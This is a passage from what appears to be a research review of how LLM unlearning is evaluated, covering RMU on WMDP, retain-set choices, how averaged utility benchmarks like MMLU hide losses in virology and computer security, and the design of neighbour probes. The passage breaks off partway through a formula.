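The objective shows why similar text causes trouble for RMU. Suppose the same passage appears equally often in both sets, and suppose, as a simplification, that training can set its activation h directly. The forget loss pulls h towards a target $c\,u$, where u is the random direction and c sets the size. The retain loss pulls h back to its original value $h_0$ with weight α. Training then minimises

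$$\lVert h - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h - h_0 \rVert^2$$

and the minimum is at

$$h = \frac{c\,u + \alpha\, h_0}{1+\alpha}$$

For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues set α, the weight on the retain loss, to 1,200. If a passage appeared in both the forget and retain data, its activation would move only 1/1,201 of the way towards the forget target, so the model would forget almost nothing about that passage. WikiText shares few passages or topics with virology papers, so the two losses rarely conflict and RMU can lower both at once.

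This is a sound reason for choosing data that help an optimiser, but the choice also decided what the training would protect. The retain loss preserved the model's behaviour on encyclopaedia articles, with nothing aimed at the biology or computing closest to the removed knowledge. Nobody had to argue that introductory virology was dispensable before leaving it without targeted protection. The experts worked on the questions that define what to remove, while the data representing everything else were chosen because they suited one algorithm.

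The unused sets might not have protected the knowledge closest to the hazardous material either. The keyword filter excluded the topics of the biosecurity questions, which include dual-use virology, so it probably removed much ordinary virology from the biology set. None of the six search terms for computing is about security, even though the paper's example of knowledge to keep is a fact about ransomware.

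### What the models lost

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models and tested them on WMDP, on all of MMLU, and on four MMLU subjects close to the removed knowledge. Scores are the percentage of four-choice questions answered correctly, so guessing gives 25.

| Test | Zephyr-7B, before → after | Yi-34B, before → after | Mixtral-8x7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology (to remove) | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
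| WMDP cyber (to remove) | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

Zephyr-7B's virology score fell from well above chance to chance level, and its computer security score lost half of its margin over chance. Its overall MMLU score fell by only one point, too little to reveal either loss. Mixtral's three-point gain in computer science after unlearning suggests that the small changes in the table mean little by themselves, but virology and computer security scores fell by at least 15 points in every model.

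These were the best results available at the time. The three older methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B removed less of the hazardous knowledge and lowered the overall MMLU score more. RMU also left knowledge further from the target almost untouched. Zephyr-7B scored 45.8% on the WMDP chemistry questions both before and after unlearning. The damage was concentrated close to the target, as the linear theory predicts.

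Li and colleagues say that RMU "unlearns too much", and describe what it removed as introductory virology and computer security. By their own sorting, at least part of this loss belongs in the top row, among the things to keep. Later tests found further damage that MMLU does not detect. In *RA²*, for example, an RMU model often failed ordinary questions when a WMDP question came first.

In one test, the unused biology and computing sets made RMU look more precise than it was. Li and colleagues ran them through Yi-34B after unlearning and found activations about as large as the original model's. They took this as a sign that RMU preserves harmless knowledge. But the biology set excluded the topics closest to the target, and the same model's virology score had fallen below chance.

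A side experiment in the paper suggests that the problem extends beyond virology. Li and colleagues used RMU to remove three subjects from Zephyr-7B and tested a related subject that should survive. They chose the three subjects partly because they were relatively separate from the rest of MMLU.

| Removed subject | Accuracy on it, before → after | Related subject to keep | Accuracy on it, before → after |
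|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 56.7 → 27.8 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 37.0 |
| Physics | 38.8 → 27.0 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 29.2 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 27.3 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 41.2 |

The score in jurisprudence fell even further than the score in law. The drop in mathematics was small in points, but the model had started less than ten points above chance and lost more than half of that margin.

Li and colleagues blame WikiText directly for the damage, since Wikipedia articles don't mark the exact boundary between what RMU should remove and what it should keep. This explanation fits the evidence on swapped retain sets, but the paper has no run with other retain data for comparison, so how much of the damage comes from WikiText is unknown.

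The target itself may also be partly responsible. RMU trains on papers and code, never on the WMDP questions, because Li and colleagues wanted methods that could remove a whole field of knowledge from a limited sample. To check how well the sample matches the questions, *SHRED* (2026) searched the forget texts for long keywords from each correct answer. It found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cyber questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. A method that brings the WMDP score down to chance must therefore remove knowledge that its forget set doesn't contain, and WikiText gives no indication of where that removal should stop.

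### How WikiText became the default

WMDP quickly became one of the standard tests. In a survey of 72 unlearning papers from 2024, Thaker and colleagues found that 31% used WMDP or TOFU, and they cite four papers that used WMDP alone. Papers that used WMDP often used WikiText as retain data. Zhu and colleagues give "following previous work" as their reason for using WikiText, even though their project was about finding better forget sets. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes the subject-specific retain sets but then trains on part of WikiText. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) uses Wikidata, a general database of facts, which has the same gap around virology and security.

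The original reason for using WikiText may not apply to methods other than RMU. Peleg and colleagues trained several methods to forget the *Challenger* disaster, using a retain set that ranged from closely related questions to distant ones. This improved the results of every method except RMU. The test covered only one topic and one small model, but it suggests that the trouble with similar retain text is partly a weakness of RMU. If so, researchers who avoid such text when using other methods are doing so unnecessarily.

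### What happened to the unused retain sets

At least three later papers have trained on the biology and computing sets or on data made from them. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation* makes the most direct swap. It tests Adaptive RMU on Zephyr-7B. This variant of RMU scales the target to the size of each forget text's original activations. The table lists the layer whose activations the method disturbs.

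| Retain data | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.7 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
| WikiText, layer 7 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 55.0 |
| Subject sets, layer 7 | 62.6 | 33.3 | 57.6 |
| Subject sets, layer 6 | 28.1 | 24.6 | 30.1 |

With the subject sets at layer 7, the model kept nearly all of its hazardous biology knowledge. At layer 6, it lost that knowledge along with most of its general knowledge. The same trade-off appeared across the 29 layers tried. WMDP biology stayed at 62% or higher at 26 of them, and MMLU fell below 40% at the other three. The collapse is not surprising, since a retain set of only biology papers and code does not directly protect general text.

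*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* attributes the failure to overlap between the retain and forget texts. On average, 20.8% of the single tokens (words or parts of words) in a biology retain document also appeared in a given forget document, as did 5.5% of the token pairs. For computing, the figures were 27.5% and 12.3%. It is hard to tell whether this overlap is large without the same figures for WikiText. The experiment also kept the settings from the WikiText runs, including a retain weight (α) of 1,200. By the formula above, a weight that large blocks forgetting wherever the two texts overlap, so the weight may have contributed to the failure as much as the data did. Tuning α again for the new retain data would have made the test fairer.

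*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) also had difficulty with the original texts, and with WikiText, especially in biology and with methods other than RMU. It gives almost the opposite explanation, that the forget and retain texts differ in so many ways that a method can reach a low loss by learning to tell the datasets apart. Both explanations could be true, since two collections can share a vocabulary and still differ in format and style. To address the problem, the paper used a language model, Gemini Flash, to turn both collections into questions and answers. After trying several combinations, the paper settled on a retain set that was half rewritten subject questions and half WikiText. This combination protects general text and a neighbouring subject together, as the worked example suggests.

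*CRISP* (2025) used the subject sets more or less as released. It removes knowledge using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features, and it drew 5,000 texts each from the biology forget and retain sets. To check what knowledge survived, it used high school and college biology tests for biology, and high school and college computer science tests for hacking. These tests match the content of the retain sets but leave out virology and computer security, the two subjects that RMU had damaged most.

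*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation* reports no virology score for its swap either. Nobody seems to have published the comparison needed to test Li and colleagues' diagnosis. It would apply the same method with WikiText and with nearby biology as retain data, match the amount forgotten, and include a virology test.

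## What utility benchmarks count and what their averages hide

So many results lack a virology score because most papers sum up everything that should survive in a single number, usually called utility. Researchers measure it with a utility benchmark, a general test run before and after unlearning. If the number hardly changes, they report that the model is still useful.

### A utility score as a set of weights

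Suppose we could list every ability and area of knowledge a model has, and measure its accuracy on each. A utility score would then be

$$U = \sum_k w_k\, a_k$$

where $a_k$ is the accuracy on ability k and $w_k$ is that ability's share of the score. The weights add up to one, and any ability the benchmark doesn't test has a weight of zero. Unlearning changes the score by

$$\Delta U = \sum_k w_k\, \Delta a_k$$

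A loss can therefore stay hidden because its weight is zero, because its weight is tiny, or because a gain somewhere else cancels it.

If the company that removed the surgeon's data checks its model with MMLU, facts about her husband, her colleagues and the hospital have zero weight in the score. The operation she helped develop might have a little weight if one of the medical questions touches on it.

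Researchers rarely write these weights down. They follow from how many questions each subject has and how someone combines the results.

### What MMLU contains

MMLU has 14,042 test questions across 57 subjects. Epoch AI's *MMLU* page lists subjects in the humanities, sciences, social sciences and professions, and says many questions require only recalling facts, applying definitions or light reasoning. EvalScope, a software library for running benchmarks, lists 265 questions on clinical knowledge, 144 on college biology and 100 on college chemistry. If every question counts equally, clinical knowledge makes up 1.9% of the score and college chemistry 0.7%. These shares depend on how many questions each subject has, not on how many people rely on it.

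The questions are in English, and the model doesn't have to write anything. Li and colleagues, for example, took the model's answer to be whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gave the highest probability. A good score doesn't show that a model can explain its choice or write a long document. The professional subjects also use exam questions, so they test what a lawyer or doctor has to know, but not the ability to draft a contract or make sense of a patient's notes.

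*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, which introduced the MMLU test, presented it as a way to find models' shortcomings across many tasks. It reported that models of the time had lopsided abilities, with nearly random accuracy on subjects such as morality and law. Unlearning papers mostly use the average score, which hides such differences between subjects. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) calls MMLU a "sanity check for utility retention", and *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes it as the "undivided general-utility control" in conventional WMDP evaluation.

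The MMLU average works as a sanity check. When CEU left a model with 26.9%, close to guessing, the failure was obvious. The average is much worse at revealing damage to one subject.

### How an average absorbs a large loss

RMU, for example, lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU scores by 26.5 points in virology and 20 in computer security. MMLU has 166 virology questions and 100 on computer security. The published virology scores fit that count, since 52.4% before RMU is 87 out of 166 and 25.9% after it is 43. The model therefore lost 44 correct answers in virology and 20 in computer security.

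If every question counts equally, these losses lower the MMLU average by

$$\frac{44 + 20}{14{,}042} \approx 0.46 \text{ of a point}$$

If every subject counts equally, they lower it by

$$\frac{26.5 + 20}{57} \approx 0.82 \text{ of a point}$$

The second way of averaging makes the damage look almost twice as large, but it is still less than one point.

The overall fall of about one point amounts to roughly 140 questions. When every question counts equally, virology and computer security account for nearly half of that fall, although they make up less than 2% of the test. A reader who sees only the average might well assume small losses across all 57 subjects.

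If Zephyr-7B lost all its knowledge of virology and its score in the subject fell to 25%, the question-weighted average would drop by only 0.32 of a point. By my calculation, that is less than the standard error of an accuracy of 58% on 14,042 questions, which is about 0.4 of a point. Using the same questions before and after unlearning makes the comparison more precise than that, but the average still wouldn't show which subject the model had lost.

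Each subject score is based on 100 to 166 questions, so its standard error is about 4 or 5 points and small changes mean little. Many of the virology questions also contain errors. But a fall of 20 points or more is far too large to be due to chance.

The same arithmetic applies to methods that never change the model. *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) turns each removal request into written rules, and its system refuses questions that match them. Utility is measured by how rarely the system refuses questions it should answer. With Qwen3-14B and rules for all three WMDP subjects, it refused 3.3% of MMLU questions. A filter that refused every MMLU question on virology and computer security, and no others, would refuse only 1.9%. There is no sign that the system refuses every question in these two subjects, but a low average refusal rate can't rule that out.

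### MT-Bench and TruthfulQA

MT-Bench covers some of what MMLU leaves out. It consists of 80 two-turn conversations, and another language model, usually GPT-4, grades the replies from 1 to 10. Li and colleagues used it to check whether models could still hold a conversation and follow instructions.

The first version of their paper shows why this matters. Two of the older unlearning methods they tried on Zephyr-7B were LLMU and SSD.

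| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr-7B | 58.5% | 7.33 |
| After LLMU | 45.2% | 1.00 |
| After SSD | 41.5% | 5.48 |
| After CUT | 57.0% | 7.20 |

LLMU scored slightly higher than SSD on MMLU, but the model it produced got the lowest possible score on MT-Bench, so that model could still choose some correct multiple-choice answers but could not give a usable reply.

The row for CUT has the opposite problem. The model lost only 0.13 on MT-Bench, but Li and colleagues found that its virology score fell from 52.4% to 22.9%. MT-Bench consists of eighty general conversations, so it barely tests any specialist subject, and a model can write fluently about things it no longer knows.

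TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite a false answer, often one that many people believe. RWKU, the benchmark about famous people, includes it among five tests of general ability. TruthfulQA measures whether a model avoids falsehoods, not how much it knows. If researchers grade free-form answers for truth alone, a model that always replies "I don't know" gets full marks. Some unlearning methods train models to give that reply, so a truthfulness score could stay the same while the model loses knowledge.

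Bae and colleagues use TruthfulQA's questions as the forget set and count refusals as successes. Another paper can use the same questions to test what a model should keep.

### TOFU's model utility

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) designed *TOFU*'s own score, model utility, so that averaging would not hide a serious failure. The score covers three sets of questions at increasing distance from the authors to be forgotten: the remaining fictitious authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) uses 400, 100 and 117 questions from these sets.

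Each set gets three measurements:

- the probability that the model gives to the correct answer
- how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the model's own answer (a measure called ROUGE)
- how likely the model finds a reworded correct answer compared with several wrong ones (the truth ratio)

Maini and colleagues rescale these nine numbers to run from zero to one, with higher values better, and take their harmonic mean:

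$$U = \frac{9}{\dfrac{1}{m_1} + \dfrac{1}{m_2} + \dots + \dfrac{1}{m_9}}$$

Suppose all nine are 0.8, so U is also 0.8. If one of them falls to 0.1, an ordinary average would be 0.72, but the harmonic mean drops to 0.45. The weights are no longer fixed, because the effect of a small change in one number is

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial m_i} = \frac{U^2}{9\, m_i^2}$$

A number half as large as another therefore has four times the pull on the score.

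This keeps a low value in any of the nine numbers from being hidden, but it can still hide losses on individual questions, because each number is an ordinary average over its set. Suppose the model completely loses 6 of the 117 world facts, and all three measurements for that set fall from 0.80 to about 0.76. Model utility then falls only from 0.80 to 0.79. If those six were the only questions about chemistry, the score would barely reflect the loss of chemistry.

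Six of the nine numbers concern authors, real or invented, and the other three come from the short list of world facts. None of them measures how well the model writes code, holds a conversation or uses another language.

Combining the three sets also hides how damage varies with distance from the forgotten data, which the sets were meant to reveal. When Maini and colleagues used GradDiff to remove 5% of the fictitious authors from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the wording scores fell sharply for the remaining fictitious authors, less for real authors and hardly at all for world facts. This is the local damage that the linear theory predicts. Someone who sees only the combined score can't tell whether a moderate fall came from heavy damage nearby or lighter damage everywhere.

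TOFU also makes retention easier than it would be in practice, because its retain set is exactly the data left after removing the forget set. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that finding a suitable retain set for a real request will itself be a challenge, and they suggest using data close in meaning to the forget set.

### MUSE's utility preservation

MUSE tests the removal of whole texts and comes in two versions, News and Books. In Books, the model has to forget the Harry Potter novels and keep what it learned from a Harry Potter fan wiki. According to *KUDA*, the forget and retain sets in News come from a random split of BBC articles published after August 2023. *BLADE* (2026) lists 889 documents to forget and 1,777 to retain for News, but only 4 and 12 for Books.

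The utility score compares the model's answers with reference answers to 100 questions about retained texts. For Books, "utility" means answering questions about Harry Potter. This is a demanding test of nearby knowledge, and more specific than anything in MMLU, but it doesn't measure any other knowledge. A model could forget chemistry, French and arithmetic without lowering its score, as long as it could still answer those 100 questions.

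In *Designing Controllable Benchmarks for LLM Unlearning*, Xiong, Pepe and Chang criticise existing retain sets as ad hoc. They describe the overlap between forgotten and retained material as absent in WMDP, slight in TOFU and high in MUSE. A method's good utility score on one of these benchmarks is therefore not evidence that it would score well on another.

They also split MUSE's retained texts by how many of their people, places and other entities appear in the forget set, and wrote questions about each part. Before unlearning, the News model did about equally well on both parts. After unlearning, it did worse on the questions with low overlap, and in some runs its answers about general world facts improved. This is unexpected if the nearest knowledge always suffers most. But shared names are a crude measure of closeness, since two articles can share a name without using the same features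 inside the model. In any case, MUSE's single utility score would have hidden the difference.

### The score also chooses the model

When researchers also use a utility score to choose a method's settings, as Zhu and colleagues did, the score's weighting affects which model they end up with.

Suppose a team compares several settings that forget equally well and picks the one with the best question-weighted MMLU score. A setting that wipes out virology loses about 46 correct answers, but the team still picks it if it gains 47 across the other 56 subjects.

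Li and colleagues tried different layers, numbers of training steps and retain weights from 1 to 10,000, and plotted the results by WMDP and MMLU accuracy. *KUDA* first tunes the method to forget very strongly and tightens the protection of retained knowledge until forgetting drops below a fixed level. It then loosens the protection slightly and tries three strengths of forgetting to find a balance with utility, which is measured by MMLU in the WMDP experiments.

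Researchers can also use utility to decide when to stop training. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) trains most methods for ten epochs (passes through the data), but stops gradient ascent and CEU after 1 to 2.5 because longer training makes utility collapse. Stopping early is sensible, but it means these methods' utility scores partly reflect the decision to stop before utility fell too low.

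Like Dorna and colleagues, *BLADE* combines forgetting and utility into one score. For KnowUndo, a benchmark on copyright and privacy, this score is the harmonic mean of forgetting, retention and MMLU accuracy. Because MMLU is only one of three parts, damage to a single academic subject is even less likely to show.

### From the 2024 survey to recent papers

Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 papers from 2024, all from a public collection of unlearning research, and found that 82% judged success with one set of questions to forget and another to retain. Almost half used at least one of five benchmarks: TOFU, WMDP, *Who's Harry Potter?*, a test of reproducing training text called TDEC, and a set of harmful questions called PKU-SafeRLHF. Papers that used these benchmarks received over 80% of the citations in the collection.

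The papers that introduced the benchmarks warned of their limits. *TOFU*, for instance, says that it does not cover all scenarios. But Thaker and colleagues found that most papers using the benchmarks cited them uncritically as measures of success.

They also describe WMDP's retain questions as the four MMLU subjects closest to the removed knowledge. However, *KUDA*, *Forget What Comes Next*, *UnlearningSoup* (2026) and *Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) use accuracy on MMLU as a whole as their main utility score for WMDP. This removes the scores that showed the damage from RMU most clearly.

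The next table lists the main tests in nine papers from 2025 and 2026, and its fourth column gives the test closest to the removed knowledge. Wang, Cong, *UnlearningSoup* and *BLADE* came from a search for papers that mention MMLU, WMDP, TOFU and MUSE, and the other five were hand-picked, so the table can't show how common each test is.

| Paper | Retain data in training | Main utility tests | Closest test | Language |
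|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, biosecurity (2025) | WikiText | MMLU, school mathematics, trivia | College biology and medicine in MMLU | English |
| *KUDA* | Fan wiki or BBC articles for MUSE, WikiText for WMDP | MUSE utility, MMLU | MUSE's retained texts | English |
| Bae and colleagues | None | Retained questions, world facts, common-sense tests | New questions that resemble the forget set | English |
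| Yang and colleagues | The benchmarks' retain sets | TOFU utility, MUSE utility, MMLU | TOFU's other authors, MUSE's retained texts | English, with others only to test forgetting |
| Pan and Wang | None | Refusals on TOFU's other authors and MMLU | TOFU's other authors | English, with others only to test forgetting |
| *BLADE* | Retain sets from TOFU, MUSE and KnowUndo | Retained questions from all three, MMLU | Retained questions from all three | English |
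| *UnlearningSoup* | The benchmarks' retain sets | MUSE utility, MMLU | MUSE's retained texts | English |
| Wang and colleagues, on TOFU | TOFU's other authors and WikiText | TOFU utility | TOFU's other authors | English |
| Cong and colleagues | Retained examples close to the forget set | TOFU utility, MUSE utility | TOFU's other authors, MUSE's retained texts | English |

The utility benchmarks in these papers cover exam knowledge, facts about authors, and the contents of news articles and a fan wiki. Only Bae and colleagues wrote new questions to resemble the forget set without belonging to it, and only Zhu and colleagues separated out the academic subjects closest to a hazardous one.

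In the language column, Yang and colleagues, and Pan and Wang, use other languages to test whether a translated question brings forgotten knowledge back. They don't test whether unlearning makes the model less useful in those languages. A model that answered worse in Hindi after unlearning could have an unchanged score on every utility test in the table.

Long answers are tested almost as rarely. Yang and colleagues have a language model judge fluency, relevance and correctness, but only on answers to questions about the forgotten material. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, RMU scored 0.3 out of 10 on these answers, while its retention score was 7.2. The model therefore wrote poor text when asked about forgotten authors, but neither score measures whether it could still write a good page about anything else. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) takes a modest step in that direction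 by including instruction-following alongside general knowledge in its WMDP tests.

None of the tests in the table covers professional work, such as advising a client or planning a laboratory course. Multiple-choice accuracy may not predict how well a model can explain viral replication to a teacher.

### The case for standard benchmarks

Despite these gaps, the standard tests have advantages. If every team wrote its own test, nobody could compare the methods. A fixed test also makes it harder to pick questions after seeing the results, and MMLU is easy to grade because a program can do it without human or AI judges.

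Results are less comparable than they look, though. Both *KUDA* and Yang and colleagues tested older methods on MUSE Books, and their original models had nearly the same utility.

| Method | Utility in *KUDA* | Utility in Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.0 | 67.0 |
| NPO | 44.8 | 37.4 |
| SimNPO | 49.6 | 42.0 |
| RMU | 58.4 | 40.3 |

RMU scores well above SimNPO in one paper and slightly below it in the other. RMU's own scores differ by 18 points between the two papers, while *KUDA* leads RMU by less than 4 points in its own comparison. The settings probably explain much of this, because RMU also forgot more in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. Teams that use the same test questions can still differ in how strongly they make a method forget. Shared code helps, and *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* uses the OpenUnlearning library to run eleven methods with mostly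 common settings. But scores copied from one paper into another can't be compared fairly unless the amount of forgetting matches.

The need to limit computation is a good reason to run MMLU, but it doesn't justify reporting only the average. Anyone who has the model's answers to all 14,042 questions can calculate the 57 subject scores without running the model again. EvalScope also lets users run only the subjects they choose.

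The best of the three arguments is that standard tests protect against hand-picked ones. A team that writes its own neighbouring questions could, even unintentionally, choose ones that its method handles well. Standard tests only limit this, since the team still decides which benchmarks to run and which scores to report. Fixed public questions can also encourage researchers to fit their methods to them, as Thaker and colleagues argue.

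Reporting all 57 subject scores would keep most of the advantages and leave less room for selection. It would have made the loss in virology obvious in any paper that used RMU. It would not show what happened to the model's knowledge of the surgeon's husband, because no MMLU subject includes him. Testing that requires writing new questions.

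## How neighbour probes decide which knowledge is close enough to test

A neighbour probe is a test question about knowledge that lies close to the removed knowledge but should survive. Researchers' definition of "close" determines which knowledge they check. In the surgeon's case, the company could ask about other surgeons, people whose Wikipedia pages link to hers, or the birth dates of people with no connection to her, and each choice would reveal different losses.

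| Measure of closeness | What it would test after the surgeon's request | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same profession | Well-known surgeons | The hospital and its director |
| Linked Wikipedia pages | Nothing, unless she has a page | Her husband and her colleagues |
| Same sentence form | Strangers' birth dates and addresses | Facts of a kind that nobody asked about her |
| Distance between texts in an encyclopaedia | Articles on surgery | People and places without an article |
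| Shared words | Other people with her surname, including her husband | Colleagues with other names |

In the linear theory, damage increases with the overlap between features inside the model. Choosing neighbour probes by profession, links or sentence form is a way of guessing where that overlap lies.

### Same profession and linked pages

The simplest way to choose neighbours is to pick people with the same job. In TOFU, the neighbours of the forgotten authors are other invented authors. For real people, *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?* (Chang and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a model that must forget J. K. Rowling but still know which river Mark Twain worked on as a steamboat pilot. A list of writers is easy to make, but it leaves out people with a closer connection to Rowling, such as the actors in the Harry Potter films.

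*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses Wikipedia links to choose neighbouring knowledge. Its targets are the 200 famous people whose Wikipedia pages get the most views. For each target, it collects the pages that the target's page links to, then filters them by popularity and with GPT-4's help, which gives 11,379 neighbour probes in total. For example, after unlearning Stephen King, a model should no longer be able to say who wrote *The Shining*, but it should still be able to say who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

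In their main experiment, Jin and colleagues removed knowledge about 100 people from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one person at a time and without retain data. The forget and neighbour scores measure how much of the correct answer's wording the model reproduced. DPO trains a model to prefer one answer over another, in this case an invented fact about the target person over a true one.

| Method | Knowledge of the target | Knowledge of neighbours | MMLU |
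|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.6 | 90.7 | 65.7 |
| Gradient ascent on text the model wrote | 41.9 | 79.0 | 64.9 |
| Gradient ascent on Wikipedia text | 41.4 | 68.1 | 65.5 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 | 64.8 |
| DPO | 41.9 | 55.2 | 64.1 |

MMLU never fell by more than 1.6 points, while the neighbour score fell by 12 to 35. The two versions of gradient ascent removed the target about equally well, but the one trained on Wikipedia text did almost twice as much damage to neighbours and still had the better MMLU score. Jin and colleagues suspect that the Wikipedia text contains a lot that isn't about the target. A page about Stephen King also mentions films and actors, so training against it probably removes facts about them too.

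The filters limit what these probes can find, because they leave only well-known facts closely related to very well-known people. The targets are among the most famous people in the world, and their neighbours have to be popular too. Jin and colleagues also kept a question only if the model already answered it correctly, which is sensible because a model can't lose knowledge it didn't have.

Later papers that use RWKU define neighbours in different ways. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses RWKU's own neighbour probes, but only for the first ten people on the list. *RepSelect* (2026) also removes the first ten people, but it uses the next ten as neighbours, whether or not their pages link to the targets. Its retain data consists of about 600 passages about those neighbours, and its 275 probe questions cover the same people. For its RWKU experiments, *GONE*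 (2026) draws its retain set entirely from the benchmark's general utility tests. This makes its neighbour score a fairly independent check, but its utility scores come from the same tests as its retain data.

*Opt-Out* (2024) applied the Wikipedia approach to retain data, using 90,954 retain examples about the 144 neighbours of its 20 targets. Chang and Lee used a stricter rule, under which two people are neighbours only if their pages link to each other. This removes passing mentions, but it still depends on what Wikipedia's editors chose to write about and link.

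### Same sentence form

Chang and Lee suspected that these measures missed damage to similarly worded questions about unrelated people. If the forget set contains "When was J. K. Rowling born?", for example, unlearning might also damage the answer to "When was Nelson Mandela born?"

To test this, they chose ten prominent people as targets, with 150 questions to forget, and built three sets of neighbours:

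- 150 questions about people in the same profession as a target
- 182 questions about people whose Wikipedia pages link to and from a target's page
- 212 questions with the same form as a group of forget questions, about people in neither of the other sets

To compare forms, GPT-4o replaced names, dates and titles with a placeholder. Chang and Lee then counted the fewest single-character changes that turn one question into the other, a number called the Levenshtein distance, and converted it into a similarity:

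$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of changes}}{\text{length of the longer question}}$$

Two questions count as having the same form if their similarity is 0.75 or above, and different forms if it is 0.4 or below. This similarity is based on wording, so it can be high even when the questions ask for different facts. Turning "When was X born?" into "Where was X born?" takes two character changes, which gives a similarity of 1 − 2/17, or 0.88. "In which year was X born?" asks for the same fact as the first question, but takes 11 changes and scores only 0.56. Chang and Lee kept every question in the first two sets at 0.4 or below, so that those sets would be close to the targets only in subject.

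Each set's score before and after unlearning averages four measures of how close the model's answers are to the right ones. Because the sets start from different scores, Chang and Lee compare them by relative utility drop:

$$\text{relative utility drop} = \frac{U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}}}{U_{\text{before}}} \times 100$$

Four methods were adjusted to forget roughly equally well, without retain data. These drops come from the published scores for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and are shown as positive numbers. IDK trains the model to answer "I don't know", and DPO trains it to prefer such a reply to the true answer.

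| Method | Same profession | Linked people | Same form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 43% | 42% | 51% |
| NPO | 43% | 43% | 52% |
| IDK | 74% | 72% | 77% |
| DPO | 70% | 76% | 82% |

The same-form questions lost the most under every method, though only by a small margin under IDK. Results for profession and links hardly differed, except under DPO. Questions that shared both form and subject with the forget set lost even more.

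Chang and Lee write that the same pattern holds on TOFU, but their table of scores contradicts this. Scores on same-form questions fell less than scores on questions about other authors under three methods, and about the same amount under NPO. The table would fit the text much better with its two columns swapped, so it may just be mislabelled. Each TOFU set also has only 34 questions, so the result for real people is more reliable.

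Questions with the same form usually ask for the same kind of fact. "When was Mandela born?" has the same wording as the question about Rowling apart from the name, but it also draws on whatever the model uses to recall birth dates. Chang and Lee tested whether only the wording mattered by having GPT-4o reword the neighbour questions after the fact. If so, rewording should have closed the gap between same-form questions and the rest, but a gap remained, though of only 2 to 9 points. The damage seems to reach the knowledge behind the questions, or at least the way the model retrieves it.

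Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. In TOFU, questions that ask for an author's full name are worded alike, and so are their answers, which repeat a phrase such as "The full name of the author is" before the name. During unlearning, the model's loss rose faster on these repeated phrases than on the names. Training was partly teaching the model not to begin answers this way, which would affect answers about every author, including those it was not meant to forget.

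They then reworded the forget questions in many ways before unlearning. The average score rose from 0.161 to 0.313 on the remaining fictitious authors, whose questions share the repeated phrasing. It rose from 0.401 to 0.485 on real authors and barely moved on world facts (0.606 to 0.610). The gain was largest where the shared wording was most common, as this mechanism predicts. However, varied questions also made the model forget in fewer steps, and shorter training does less damage by itself.

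### Same-form questions as retain data

If scores drop most on same-form questions, those questions may also be the best ones to train on. Chang and Lee used each of the three neighbour sets in turn as retain data and tested on all three. The table shows the share of its original score that the model kept, averaged over their four methods with the ordinary next-word retain loss.

| Retain data | Same profession | Linked people | Same form |
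|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 42% | 34% |
| Same profession | 45% | 43% | 38% |
| Linked people | 50% | 50% | 39% |
| Same form | 50% | 46% | 53% |

Same-form retain data protected other same-form questions best, by an average of 14.7 points over the other two sets. With the KL penalty, the advantage was about 7 points. Same-form data also matched the linked set on questions about people in the same profession and did only slightly worse on questions about linked people. A company that can use only one retain set when removing a person from a model therefore has good reason to copy the form of the forget questions.

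The smaller differences don't mean much. With the KL penalty, training on same-profession questions left the model with 38% of its original score on such questions, less than the 43% it kept with no retain data. The experiments used one model and ten targets, and Chang and Lee did not test the removal of hazardous or copyrighted material. Even in the best result in the table, the model lost almost half of its original score on questions about people who were not unlearning targets.

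### Distance between text embeddings

All the measures so far sort questions into neighbours and everything else. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a scale of closeness based on embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The paper takes the term "ripple effect" from model editing, where it referred to facts that follow logically from an edited one, and uses it for any unintended change in related knowledge.

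The benchmark for WMDP's biology questions took four steps to build and use:

1. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, named the Wikipedia topic behind each of the 1,273 WMDP questions, which gave 584 seed topics.
2. A search program found the 1,000 articles in English Wikipedia whose embeddings lay closest to each seed topic.
3. Claude extracted facts from these articles and wrote five multiple-choice questions about each, for a total of 352,961 different questions.
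4. The researchers tested models before and after unlearning and averaged the change in accuracy at each distance.

For a seed topic c, the ripple effect at distance x is

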